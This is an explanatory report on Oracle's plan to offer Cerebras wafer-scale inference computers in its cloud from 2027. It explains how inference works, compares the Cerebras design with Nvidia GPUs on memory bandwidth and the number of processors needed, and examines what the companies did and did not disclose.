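# Oracle's plan to offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027

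## Oracle, Cerebras and how AI models answer requests

On 27 October 2026, the American software and cloud company Oracle and the AI processor maker Cerebras Systems announced that Oracle's cloud would offer a service in 2027 that runs on Cerebras computers. The service is for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Dina reported in *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (2026) that Oracle did not say how much Cerebras hardware it would use.

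Oracle is best known for its database, but it also rents out computers in its data centres, along with software services, through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). In June 2025, Oracle said that hundreds of AI companies, including Fireworks AI and Soniox, were using OCI to train models or run inference (Oracle, 2025). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trained its GPT-6 Astra model on an OCI cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and used the same cluster to serve users, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), which summarises an Nvidia press release.

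Those processors were GPUs (graphics processing units), which run most AI models and are a market Nvidia dominates. OCI is now adding other types of chip. On the day of the Cerebras announcement, Oracle (2026) said it would offer Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Oracle would also add OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño. Oracle is expanding its Nvidia clusters too, so it will offer Cerebras alongside its GPUs.

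Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), a processor the size of a dinner plate. It delivered its first computers in 2020 and a second generation in 2022. In the company's May share prospectus, the founders admit that they had few customers at first, mostly in supercomputing and the life sciences (Cerebras, 2026). Demand came later, when large numbers of people were using AI models and wanted faster answers. Cerebras now sells machines and runs its own cloud. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 14 May 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

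### From prompt to answer

When a programmer pastes a long file of code into an AI assistant and asks why the program crashes, software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Usually a common word is one token and a rare word is several. In this example, the prompt might be 3,000 tokens long and the answer 500.

The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Software also represents each token as a list of numbers, and each of the model's layers in turn combines that list with the weights.

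The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. All 3,000 tokens are available from the start, so the processor can work on them in parallel. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query by the key of each earlier token, and the larger the result, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. This step, called attention, allows the word "crashes" at the end of the prompt to pick up information from a faulty line 2,000 tokens earlier. Prefill ends with a probability for every token that could come first in the answer.

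In the next stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then processes that token and produces probabilities for the next one, and this repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. These steps cannot run in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it. A small "draft" model can partly avoid this limit by guessing several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. Cerebras trains such draft models for its customers. But the large model's passes must still run one after another, and the processor has to read weights from memory again in each pass, so the speed of decode depends heavily on the speed of memory.

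Generating each new token also requires the keys and values of all the text before it. These do not change as the answer grows, because a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. The machine therefore stores them in what engineers call the KV (key-value) cache instead of recomputing them. Without the cache, the model would have to process 3,000 tokens to produce the first token of the programmer's answer, 3,001 for the second and 3,499 for the last, or about 1.6 million in total. With the cache, it processes 3,499 in total. But the cache takes up memory. It grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own.

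Prefill mostly needs computing power and decode mostly needs fast memory, so an operator can run them on different machines, which is called disaggregated inference. On 1 December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia, its largest competitor, announced a system of this type, in which Nvidia GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras computers write the answer (Nvidia, 2026). The keys and values must cross a network from the GPUs to the Cerebras computers before decode can start, and the companies designed the network with that transfer in mind.

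### Speed for one user and output of the whole machine

What the programmer notices is tokens per second per user, the rate at which one answer appears. At 50 tokens per second the 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and at 500 tokens per second it takes one. (The wait for prefill comes on top.)

Most people will wait ten seconds for the answer to a single question. The delay matters more for an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, because each call to the model has to finish before the next can begin. When General Compute, a small cloud company, announced its own agreement with Cerebras in September 2026, it pointed out that a coding agent plans, writes, tests and revises, with a delay at each step. Forty calls like the programmer's take almost seven minutes at the slower rate and forty seconds at the faster one.

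The machine's owner also cares about throughput, or total output. The machine costs the same to buy however many tokens it produces, so higher throughput makes each token cheaper. Owners usually raise throughput by batching, in which the processor reads a weight from memory once and uses it to compute the next token of many users' answers. But a bigger batch requires more calculation and more KV cache reads in each step, so each step takes longer and every user's answer arrives more slowly.

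Suppose one machine serves 100 users at 50 tokens per second each, or 5,000 in total, and another serves five users at 600 each, or 3,000 in total. The second is twelve times as fast for each user, but it produces 40% fewer tokens overall. If the two machines cost the same to buy and run, each token from the second costs the owner two-thirds more. A claim that one computer is many times faster than another therefore means little unless it is clear whether it refers to speed per user or total output. Operators can also adjust a single machine to trade some of one for the other, and Cerebras lists among its services tuning a customer's system to balance delay, throughput and cost.

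### One processor from a whole wafer

Chip makers build processors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. They ordinarily repeat one design many times over the disc, then cut it apart and package the pieces as separate chips. A large AI model needs more memory than one such chip offers, so operators link many chips together, and the chips spend time and electricity passing data to each other. Cerebras's founders write that communication within a chip is thousands of times faster than communication between chips, so they wanted to keep as much of it as possible on one piece of silicon.

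Cerebras therefore leaves the wafer whole. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its processor, a square about 21.5 centimetres on a side with an area of 46,225 square millimetres. Each of the two chips in Nvidia's B200 package has one fifty-eighth of that area. The current Cerebras processor, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores, or small calculating units, and memory on the same silicon. This memory is SRAM, a fast type that takes up a lot of area for each byte. According to ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026), a Russian-language account of the joint announcement, Cerebras and Oracle attribute the service's speed to this layout because data travels a shorter distance and less of it has to pass between separate chips.

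Manufacturing flaws are the classic problem with such a large chip. If a wafer has twenty flaws scattered at random, a manufacturer who cuts it into sixty chips loses at most twenty of them and can sell the rest, but one who keeps it whole has a single chip with twenty flaws. *Oracle Just Put a Target on Nvidia Back*, a post on the commentary blog Leading So People Will Follow, describes the remedy, which is to build in spare cores and route signals around the bad ones. Small cores make this practical. Dividing the area of the WSE-3 by its 900,000 cores gives about a twentieth of a square millimetre each, so a flaw that disables one core, or even a few dozen, removes very little of the chip's capacity.

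The founders say they also had to work out how to power the chip without melting the circuit board, how to package it without cracking it, and how to keep the coolant from warming up before it reached the far side. By their account, every earlier attempt to sell a wafer-scale processor had failed. Cerebras is now producing the third generation of its processor. It builds each one into a computer, the CS-3, that supplies the power and cooling. Two further generations, the CS-4 and CS-5, are on its roadmap for 2027.

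Even with wafer-sized chips, Cerebras still connects several CS-3s to build larger systems. S&P Global reported doubts about whether the design will stay efficient as models grow.

### Three ways to get Cerebras computing

A customer can buy the machines and install them on its own premises. Cerebras offers this to organisations that want full control of their data and equipment, such as national laboratories and defence agencies. The buyer must provide the capital, space and electricity.

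Cerebras's own cloud removes that burden because Cerebras runs the machines. Customers send requests over the internet and either pay by the token or reserve capacity for longer periods. This side of the business has overtaken hardware sales in revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought in $126.0 million of the company's $180.1 million revenue, according to its quarterly results (Cerebras, 2026).

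Finally, customers can use Cerebras machines through another company's cloud, which is what Oracle plans to offer. The customer deals with Oracle, so a firm that already keeps its data and applications in OCI could add fast inference without taking on a new supplier. Core42, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, was already offering Cerebras inference by August 2025, according to Cerebras (2025). Amazon announced a partnership with Cerebras in March 2026, and General Compute followed in September. Cerebras also has an agreement with Microsoft that could bring in revenue from the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

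In its prospectus, Cerebras counts Microsoft's and Amazon's online marketplaces among its partner clouds, along with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A marketplace may only take the customer's order, which machines elsewhere then fulfil. That seems to have been the case at Amazon, since the prospectus also describes a separate agreement under which Amazon would become the first of the very large cloud companies to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres. Oracle's plan also goes beyond a marketplace listing, since Dina reported that the computers will run in Oracle's data centres.

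Nobody can test the Oracle service yet, so the evidence about it is indirect. The companies have described their plans. The chip's published design can be used to calculate how fast it could run, and outside testers have measured Cerebras machines in use elsewhere. Other clouds began working with the same hardware earlier, and their experience gives some idea of how long such a service takes to open and who gets to use it. Company accounts show what customers have paid Cerebras so far and what they have contracted to buy.

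## What Oracle and Cerebras announced

During AI World, Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas, Oracle and Cerebras jointly announced that Oracle planned to open a service named Cerebras Inference on OCI to its cloud customers in calendar year 2027. Oracle's financial year 2027 is a different period, which runs from June to May and had already begun. The service could open between two and fourteen months after the announcement.

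The companies are targeting AI labs, enterprises and developers of interactive applications, according to *Cerebras to bring fast AI inference to Oracle cloud* (Sugue, 2026). That covers almost anyone who pays for inference, but the intended use is narrower, mainly agents that reason at length or take many actions in a row. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's co-founder and chief executive, argued that speed matters because an agent needs inference at every step, much the same case General Compute had made in September.

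This is true only of the model's part of the job. The coding agent's forty calls take 400 seconds on the slower machine and 40 on the faster one. But if the agent also spends five minutes running the programmer's tests on ordinary processors, the whole job falls from 700 seconds to 340, so it is only about twice as fast even though inference is ten times as fast.

Neither company promised a particular speed. Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of OCI, called the service "another ultrafast and deterministic option". "Deterministic" could mean that each step of inference takes a predictable time, which would spare users an occasional long wait, or that the same prompt always produces the same answer. Thiagarajan did not say which, but he probably meant timing, because he went on to talk about agents that respond quickly.

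### The link to Dedicated AI Clusters

The companies also connected the service with Dedicated AI Clusters, which Oracle sells within OCI Enterprise AI, its AI platform for businesses. Each cluster is a group of processors that one customer reserves to run models or fine-tune them (train them further on the customer's own data). Oracle keeps other customers' work off those processors and charges for the time reserved. The usual alternative is on-demand inference, in which many customers share the same machines and pay for what they use.

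A reserved cluster suits a customer with steady traffic, because the customer pays for capacity even when it is idle. Suppose a cluster costs $100 an hour and can generate ten million tokens an hour. The customer pays $10 per million tokens if it uses the full capacity, but $100 if it uses only a tenth. In return, the customer shares no batches with other companies, so a surge in their requests cannot slow its answers.

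It is less clear whether the Cerebras service will be separate from Oracle's existing clusters. Sugue writes that it will sit "alongside" Oracle's existing AI infrastructure, including the clusters, which suggests a separate product. ServerNews describes the partnership as involving Oracle's existing inference facilities, including the clusters. If so, customers might be able to reserve Cerebras computers as they now reserve GPUs.

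The second arrangement would suit an AI lab or a large company. It might be of little use to a small developer, because a large model needs several CS-3s and the smallest reservation could be expensive. Since the companies named developers among the intended customers, Oracle may also sell access by the token, but it has not said so.

### What the companies left out

Sugue's account of the announcement does not include a price, contract value or location, or name an AI model or a generation of Cerebras machine. The companies gave no date more precise than 2027. Some of these gaps make the service's performance harder to predict.

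The choice of model probably matters most. A small model needs fewer reads from memory for each token than a large one, so the speed Cerebras has reached with one model is a poor guide to its speed with another. Any cloud can run a model whose developer has released the weights under a suitable licence, but Oracle would need an agreement to offer a model whose developer keeps them private. An AI lab could bring its own model, so Oracle's catalogue would matter less to that lab.

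The generation matters because Cerebras has both the CS-4 and the CS-5 on its roadmap for 2027. Existing measurements of the CS-3 will be a fair guide to the hardware if Oracle installs that computer, but a poorer guide if it waits for a newer one. Waiting would also mean that a late release of the new computer could delay Oracle's service.

The service's location matters for legal reasons and for speed. Some customers must keep data within a particular country, so they could not use a service that Oracle opened only in the United States. Distance also adds delay. If the round trip across an ocean takes a tenth of a second, a programmer reading a single answer will hardly notice, but an agent that makes forty calls will take four seconds longer, on top of the forty seconds that the calls themselves take on the faster machine.

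Oracle did not disclose how much Cerebras hardware it plans to offer. An installation of ten machines could answer an individual request as fast as one with ten thousand, but only the larger one could handle a substantial part of a large AI lab's work.

Oracle has been more specific about other suppliers. At the previous AI World, in October 2025, it agreed to install an initial 50,000 MI450 GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, starting in the third quarter of 2026, and to add more from 2027 (AMD, 2025). The Cerebras announcement doesn't include a quantity or a starting quarter that customers and investors could check.

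This alone does not show that the order is small. Oracle and Google also left out capacity, price and the exact processor models when they announced their agreement, which covers a much better-established chip, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Oracle may not have settled the amount, may want to see how much customers order first, or may prefer to keep its purchases private.

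### Feldman's "at large scale"

In an interview with Reuters, Feldman was less reserved than Oracle. He called the deal a "massive expansion" of Cerebras's base of top-tier customers and added, "We're being deployed in other people's data centers at large scale" (Nellis, 2026, *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*).

The remark supports the report that the machines will stand in Oracle's own buildings, but it is weak evidence of the deal's size. Feldman gave no number of machines, amount of power or sum of money. He also spoke in the present tense about "other people's data centers" in general, although the Oracle service will not open until 2027, so he may have been counting other agreements, such as the one with Amazon. He heads the company selling the machines, so he has an interest in making the deal sound big.

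Feldman and Oracle may also have different ideas of what is large, so Cerebras could honestly call an order large that Oracle considered too small to mention. Suppose, for illustration, that Oracle spent $1 billion on Cerebras computers. Dina reported that analysts expect Cerebras to take in almost $3 billion in 2027, so the order would equal about a third of its revenue that year. Nellis reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put Nvidia's revenue from its newest systems at up to $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre power. At that top figure, $1 billion would buy Oracle only 25 megawatts of Nvidia systems, and Oracle is planning for several thousand megawatts.

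Oracle might not pay for all the machines. It did not disclose how it would finance the chips it announced that day, and it had told investors in September that customers were increasingly paying for chips. An AI lab could buy Cerebras computers that Oracle then houses and runs. The amount of hardware would then depend on the lab's budget as well as Oracle's.

### What Oracle's chief executive said in March

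Oracle had already mentioned Cerebras on an earnings call in March 2026. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that Oracle kept offering the latest accelerators, which are processors built for AI and similar work. His examples included the newest Nvidia and AMD products and "emerging designs" from companies such as Cerebras and Positron, another AI hardware start-up. Some reports took this to mean that Oracle's infrastructure already included Cerebras chips.

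Magouyrk was describing Oracle's general approach to new hardware, and he did not name a Cerebras service, a customer or a data centre. His wording could suggest that Cerebras computers were already available, because he used the present tense for what Oracle offers and listed Cerebras with Nvidia and AMD, whose chips Oracle's customers could already rent. AMD's had been available on OCI since 2024.

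The October announcement makes the stronger reading unlikely. Thiagarajan said that Cerebras "will add" an option to Oracle's range, which would be an odd way to describe something customers could already order. Feldman's comment about an expanded customer base also suggests that Oracle was a new customer, or at least had not been a significant one.

Both statements could still be true. Oracle could have been testing a few Cerebras machines in March, or running some for a single client, without selling a general service. More likely, Magouyrk was naming companies whose products Oracle intended to offer. His other example, Positron, fits this explanation, because Nellis's list of the suppliers that Oracle added in October includes Cerebras but not Positron.

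Knowing whether Oracle has already installed Cerebras machines would help in judging the 2027 date. If Oracle had run them for seven months, it would already have dealt with their unusual power and cooling needs, and would mainly have to add capacity and connect the service to its billing and security systems. Without evidence of an earlier installation, it is safer to assume that Oracle is starting from nothing, or close to it.

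### Oracle's other chip announcements

Cerebras was one of several chip suppliers in Oracle's announcements that day, and Nvidia had the largest part. Oracle said it would expand to "multi-gigawatt scale" with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. Companies often describe very large data centres by their electrical power, which limits how many chips they can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

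The main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 Rubin GPUs so they can work together on one model. 24/7 Wall St. reported that OCI customers could use it from the day of the announcement. They could also rent Nvidia's Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor, without the GPUs, according to *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026).

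Oracle also plans a smaller Nvidia system, the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8, according to TMTPost's *英伟达与甲骨文扩大AI基础设施合作，Vera Rubin系统部署规模将达数吉瓦级*. Roach describes planned clusters in which Intel's Xeon 6 processors manage the Rubin GPUs. These are probably the same systems, and they may explain why Dina mentions an Intel deal at the conference. The day's news also involved SambaNova Systems, an inference chip maker in which Intel is an investor. Oracle intends to install SambaNova's SambaRack SN50 for AI labs (SambaNova, 2026).

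Oracle will start offering Google's TPUs in its cloud in 2027 and add more over several years. It will be the first very large cloud company other than Google to offer them. The current generation comes in two versions, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文将于2027年在云平台提供谷歌TPU*. Deutscher reports that OpenAI said in August that its Jalapeño chip could run some open-source models 1.5 times as fast as competing chips.

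| Product | Main use | Stated scale | Stated timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Training and inference | Several gigawatts planned | Available on 27 October 2026, expansion to follow | Nellis; 24/7 Wall St. |
| Nvidia HGX Rubin NVL8 | Training and inference | Eight GPUs per system, no total reported | Planned | TMTPost |
| Google TPU | Training and inference | Undisclosed | From 2027, growing over several years | EconoTimes |
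| Cerebras Inference on OCI | Inference | Undisclosed | 2027 | Sugue; Dina |
| SambaNova SambaRack SN50 | Inference | No figure reported | Planned | Nellis; SambaNova |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Inference | No figure reported | Planned | Deutscher |

### Whether Oracle is moving away from Nvidia

Oracle is increasing its Nvidia purchases while it prepares to add the new chips, which suggests that it is not replacing Nvidia. Nvidia's is the only AI accelerator in the table that customers could use immediately, and the only one for which Oracle gave even a rough total. Oracle had already made a very large commitment to Nvidia in October 2025, when it announced Zettascale10, a system connecting hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs across several data centres (Oracle, 2025).

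Oracle could buy more from Nvidia each year and still depend on it less. For example, if Oracle went from one gigawatt of only Nvidia systems to three gigawatts of Nvidia systems and one of other chips, its Nvidia capacity would triple while Nvidia's share fell from 100% to 75%. Oracle has not published the figures needed to calculate Nvidia's actual share of its capacity. The new suppliers could reduce that share, but they may supply too little to change it noticeably.

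The network is better evidence of Oracle's independence. Nellis reports that even Oracle's new Nvidia systems will use Oracle's Acceleron networking chips in place of some of Nvidia's. Acceleron will also connect the TPUs to the rest of the data centre, although Google's technology will link the TPUs to each other. A common network should make it easier for Oracle to house processors from different companies and connect them all to customers' databases. Oracle has not said whether the Cerebras computers will use Acceleron.

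Thiagarajan explained Oracle's reasoning by saying that "different AI workloads have different compute needs" and that customers could choose according to performance, throughput and economics. This makes technical sense. A company that summarises a million documents overnight wants cheap tokens and does not care how fast each summary appears, so a machine with high total output suits it. A company whose programmers wait for a coding agent may pay more per token for speed.

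Magouyrk put more emphasis on how much computing customers want. In the conference keynote, he presented the wider range of partners as a way to meet surging demand, according to 강 (2026), in *[오라클 AI 월드 2026] 오라클, 오픈AI와 협력 확대…AI 칩 공급망도 다변화*. Google gave a similar reason for supplying Oracle, saying that demand for AI computing had outgrown what any single cloud company could house.

If Oracle mainly wants speed that its GPUs cannot provide, Cerebras has a secure place for as long as it remains faster. But Oracle's interest could fade when chip supply improves if it mainly wants more chips from whoever can deliver them. Oracle could also want another supplier so that it can bargain harder with Nvidia over price, though it would not advertise that motive.

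Even if the first explanation is right, Cerebras will have competitors. SambaNova and OpenAI also make chips for inference, Google has a TPU for it, and Oracle is offering SambaNova's machines to AI labs, a group Cerebras also hopes to serve. Thiagarajan referred to "another" ultrafast option. OCI customers will be able to compare several of these products under one contract, which is good for them but bad for any supplier whose advantage turns out to be small.

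Nvidia GPUs and Cerebras computers can work together, so neither has to displace the other. Under the multiyear agreement the two companies announced in December, the GPUs can handle prefill while the Cerebras computers handle decode. Oracle will have both kinds of machine but has not announced a service that combines them.

### What the plan commits each company to

Oracle has announced that it intends to offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027. In its standard notice about future products, Oracle warns customers not to base purchases on them and reserves the right to change their timing and price. If a company put off buying another inference service and Oracle's was then delayed until 2028, the company would probably have no claim against Oracle based on the announcement alone.

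Investors have somewhat more protection than customers. Both companies have publicly traded shares, and American securities law forbids them to mislead investors about important facts, so announcing a service they did not intend to open would be legally risky. The law is more lenient towards an honest forecast that proves wrong, particularly if the company gave suitable warnings. American courts have also often found phrases as loose as "at large scale" too vague to support a lawsuit.

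Under the plan, Cerebras will supply working computers and the software to run models on them, while also serving OpenAI, Amazon and its own cloud. Its contract with Oracle may well include minimum purchases, delivery dates and penalties for delay. The companies have not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle must buy anything if demand is weak, or what Cerebras owes if its machines are late. Outsiders can check only the promise that OCI customers will be able to use the service by 31 December 2027. Oracle could keep that promise with a small installation in a single data centre.

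## What the chip's design implies for speed

The published design of the Wafer-Scale Engine sets an upper bound on its speed, though Oracle and Cerebras have not promised a speed. For a single user, that bound depends mainly on how fast the processor can read its memory.

### The bound from memory bandwidth

To decode one token, a processor has to use all of the model's active weights, the ones that help produce that token. It multiplies each weight by a number that represents the text so far, adds the result to a running total, and doesn't need that weight again until the next token. A model with 70 billion active weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. If each weight takes up two bytes, the processor also has to read 140 GB per token.

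On a GPU, reading the model's weights from memory takes far longer than the calculation. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on the A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The chip can calculate fast enough for more than 10,000 tokens per second, but its memory can deliver the 14 GB of weights only about 145 times per second. A single user therefore gets at most about 145 tokens per second, and the calculating units sit idle most of the time.

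Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a survey of AI processors, express this as a simple upper bound:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia lists a total bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second (TB/s) for its DGX B200, a computer with eight GPUs, so each GPU reads 8 TB/s. Dividing that by 140 GB gives 57 tokens per second. The WSE-3 reads 21,000 TB/s, according to Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage*, which works out to 150,000 tokens per second.

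Oracle's customers can already rent Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, which read 19.2 TB/s each, according to Nvidia. That raises the bound for one GPU to 137 tokens per second. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter instead of two shrinks the model to 35 GB and raises every bound fourfold, usually at some risk to the quality of the answers.

A processor can also read far fewer bytes per token than it stores. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each token. At two bytes per parameter, a processor must store 93 GB but reads only 26 GB per token. This is why some very large models can answer faster than much smaller ones.

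The KV cache has the opposite effect, because the processor must read it as well as the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's openly available Llama family, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 42.9 GB when the text is about 131,000 tokens long. That reduces the bound on a B200 from 57 tokens per second to 44.

### Why wafers run far below the bound

The 21 PB/s is the total for the whole wafer if all 900,000 cores read from memory at once. Each core has about 49 kilobytes of memory next to it, which it can read at roughly 23 gigabytes per second. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) warns that such totals are not directly comparable with the bandwidth of a GPU's memory.

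A core that needs data from elsewhere has to wait for it. The wafer has no memory that all cores share, and communication takes longer the further apart two cores are, as *MeshRT* (2026) explains. The cores form a grid of 762 by 1,172, so a message between opposite corners takes more than 1,900 steps from one core to the next. The weights of each layer of a model are spread across many cores. Each core computes part of the layer's result, and the cores have to communicate across the grid to combine these parts before the next calculation can start.

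In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) model decode time as the longer of memory-reading time and calculation time, plus the time processors spend waiting for each other. They assume three such synchronisations per layer and put the delay for each at 0.8 microseconds or more on a hypothetical wafer-sized chip.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, so it needs 240 synchronisations per token, which take 192 microseconds. Reading the weights at 21 PB/s takes only 7 microseconds. The calculation takes about 9, based on the estimate of the WSE-3's computing power in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. (Cerebras advertises eight times as much computing power, but it assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications.) The total is about 200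 microseconds per token, or 5,000 tokens per second, a thirtieth of the speed that memory bandwidth alone would allow.

This estimate is rough because the chip that Davies and colleagues modelled has a quarter of the WSE-3's memory, and nobody measured the 0.8 microseconds on a Cerebras machine. But even if the true delay were half as long, the wafer would still spend most of its time on communication.

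*WaferLLM* (2025) found a similar loss on the previous generation, the WSE-2. It compared the wafer, running inference software written for the study, with an A100 GPU. The wafer was 606 times as fast at multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, the main operation in decode, but only 38 times as fast at decoding with whole models. The paper attributes the difference to limitations in Cerebras's hardware and software, and to the design of existing models.

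Software can recover some of this speed. Cerebras said its first inference service used only a fraction of the wafer's peak bandwidth. The company then rewrote the main calculations and let data move on and off the wafer while the cores were working. The Next Platform reported that four linked CS-3s went from 450 to 2,100 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model within months. Even the higher speed is only 1.4% of the memory bound. Oracle's service could therefore become faster after it opens, without new hardware.

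Davies and colleagues found that extra bandwidth alone brings smaller and smaller gains, because the waiting time stays the same. But *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the CS-4 runs the same kind of wafer at twice the clock speed, so calculation and communication on the wafer speed up too. Cerebras's (2026) claim that the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the CS-3 is therefore plausible. Each CS-4 wafer has 2,250 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, yet Cerebras claims a speed lead over GPU systems of at most 30 times.

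### How GPUs exceed the bound for one chip

The bound of 57 tokens per second applies to a single B200. Operators usually split a large model across several GPUs, which each store a slice of every layer and read their slices at the same time. The eight GPUs in a DGX B200 can together read 64 TB/s, which raises the bound to 457 tokens per second.

The GPUs then have to combine their results over cables and switches, again several times per layer. Davies and colleagues estimated the speed of the same Llama model on chips based on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to which the B200 belongs. They assumed slower memory than the B200 has, but also a more compact model. In their estimates, eight chips reached 486 tokens per second, 32 reached about 1,200 and 128 reached about 2,100. Sixteen times as many chips were only about four times as fast because, with 128 chips, synchronisation took up roughly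 three-quarters of the time per token.

These estimates favour GPUs, since they leave out software delays and assume very fast links. They still show that bandwidth does not ultimately separate the two designs, because an operator can always get more of it by adding GPUs. Wafers keep an advantage in communication. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) points out that with small batches, communication between GPUs can take as long as the computation.

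Speculative decoding also allows speeds above the bound. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so the processor may get several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights. If each pass produces three tokens on average, the bound for eight B200s rises from 457 to about 1,370 tokens per second, before accounting for the time the draft model takes. A GPU can check the extra tokens with otherwise idle calculating units. Wafers benefit too, and the Cerebras release that reached 2,100 tokens per second used the technique.

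Speculative decoding makes speed less regular, because some text is easier to guess than other text. Cerebras told its users to expect speeds to vary by 20% above or below the average. If Oracle also uses speculative decoding, "deterministic" inference cannot mean that every answer arrives at exactly the same rate.

### How many wafers a model needs

Cerebras achieves its bandwidth by keeping the weights in SRAM, on the same silicon as the cores. GPUs keep them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SRAM is much faster, but it covers half of the WSE-3 and still holds only 44 GB. Xie, Nanos and Kan point out that a single modern HBM stack holds 36 GB and that a GPU can have eight of them.

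The table compares the makers' specifications and shows what they imply for two models. The smaller is the 140 GB model used so far. The larger has a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each, or 500 GB.

| | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia Rubin | WSE-3 (CS-3) | WSE-3 Turbo (CS-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per processor | 180 GB | 288 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
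| Bound for the 140 GB model, tokens per second | 57 | 137 | 150,000 | 309,000 |
| Processors needed to hold 140 GB | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Processors needed to hold 500 GB | 3 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

Cerebras cannot avoid this by keeping the weights in cheaper memory outside the wafer. A CS-3 exchanges data with other machines at 1.2 terabits per second, or 150 GB/s, so it would need almost a second to load 140 GB of weights for each token.

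The connection is slow partly because of how TSMC prints the wafer. The WSE-3 consists of 84 tiles, which must all be identical so that the wiring continues from one to the next. According to Xie, Nanos and Kan, Cerebras would have to put any added circuits for outside connections in every tile. Those in the middle of the wafer would take space from the cores and connect to nothing.

Cerebras therefore splits a large model by layers. If the 80-layer Llama model is split across four wafers, the first could hold layers 1 to 20, the second layers 21 to 40, and so on. Each wafer sends the next wafer only the intermediate results for the current token, which are tiny compared with the weights. But the wafers work on each token in turn, so using four does not make a single answer faster. This is why the bound of 150,000 tokens per second uses the bandwidth of one wafer. To keep all four in use,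 an operator needs at least four requests in progress at once.

Each transfer between wafers also adds a delay, of about 5 microseconds on the CS-3. With four wafers this hardly matters. A model with ten trillion parameters, at half a byte each, would need 114 wafers, and the transfers alone would take 570 microseconds per token. That would limit the speed to about 1,750 tokens per second even if reading, calculation and synchronisation within each wafer took no time. The CS-4 can cut each transfer to 2 microseconds, and Cerebras (2026), extrapolating from internal tests, says the system can deliver more than 1,000 tokens per second on models of this size.

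SRAM is also improving slowly. The three generations of the Wafer-Scale Engine have held 18, 40 and 44 GB, and Xie, Nanos and Kan report that SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking in newer manufacturing processes. Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory chips (DRAM) on the wafer, but only in the CS-6. It is targeting 2027 for the CS-5, the generation before that, so Oracle's first machines will probably lack the extra memory.

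*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) concludes that designs relying on SRAM alone are insufficient, because language models soon outgrew them. Cerebras replies that such designs already scale economically to the largest models. Large models can run on wafers, since Cerebras serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that way. But the company also says that adding DRAM would make its systems ten times smaller, which suggests that today's machines need a lot of silicon just to store the model.

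### Long prompts and many users

The wafer counts in the table leave little room for the KV cache. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each token adds about a third of a megabyte to the cache. Four wafers have 176 GB in total, and the weights take up 140 GB. The remaining 36 GB can hold 31 conversations like the programmer's, with 3,500 tokens each.

Coding agents' prompts are much longer because they include files, instructions and the results of earlier steps. Xie, Nanos and Kan collected about 432,000 requests from popular coding agents and found that a typical one contained 96,300 tokens. One such request needs 32 GB of cache, so the four wafers could hold only one at a time. Ten such requests and the model's weights would need 456 GB, which would take eleven wafers or three B200s.

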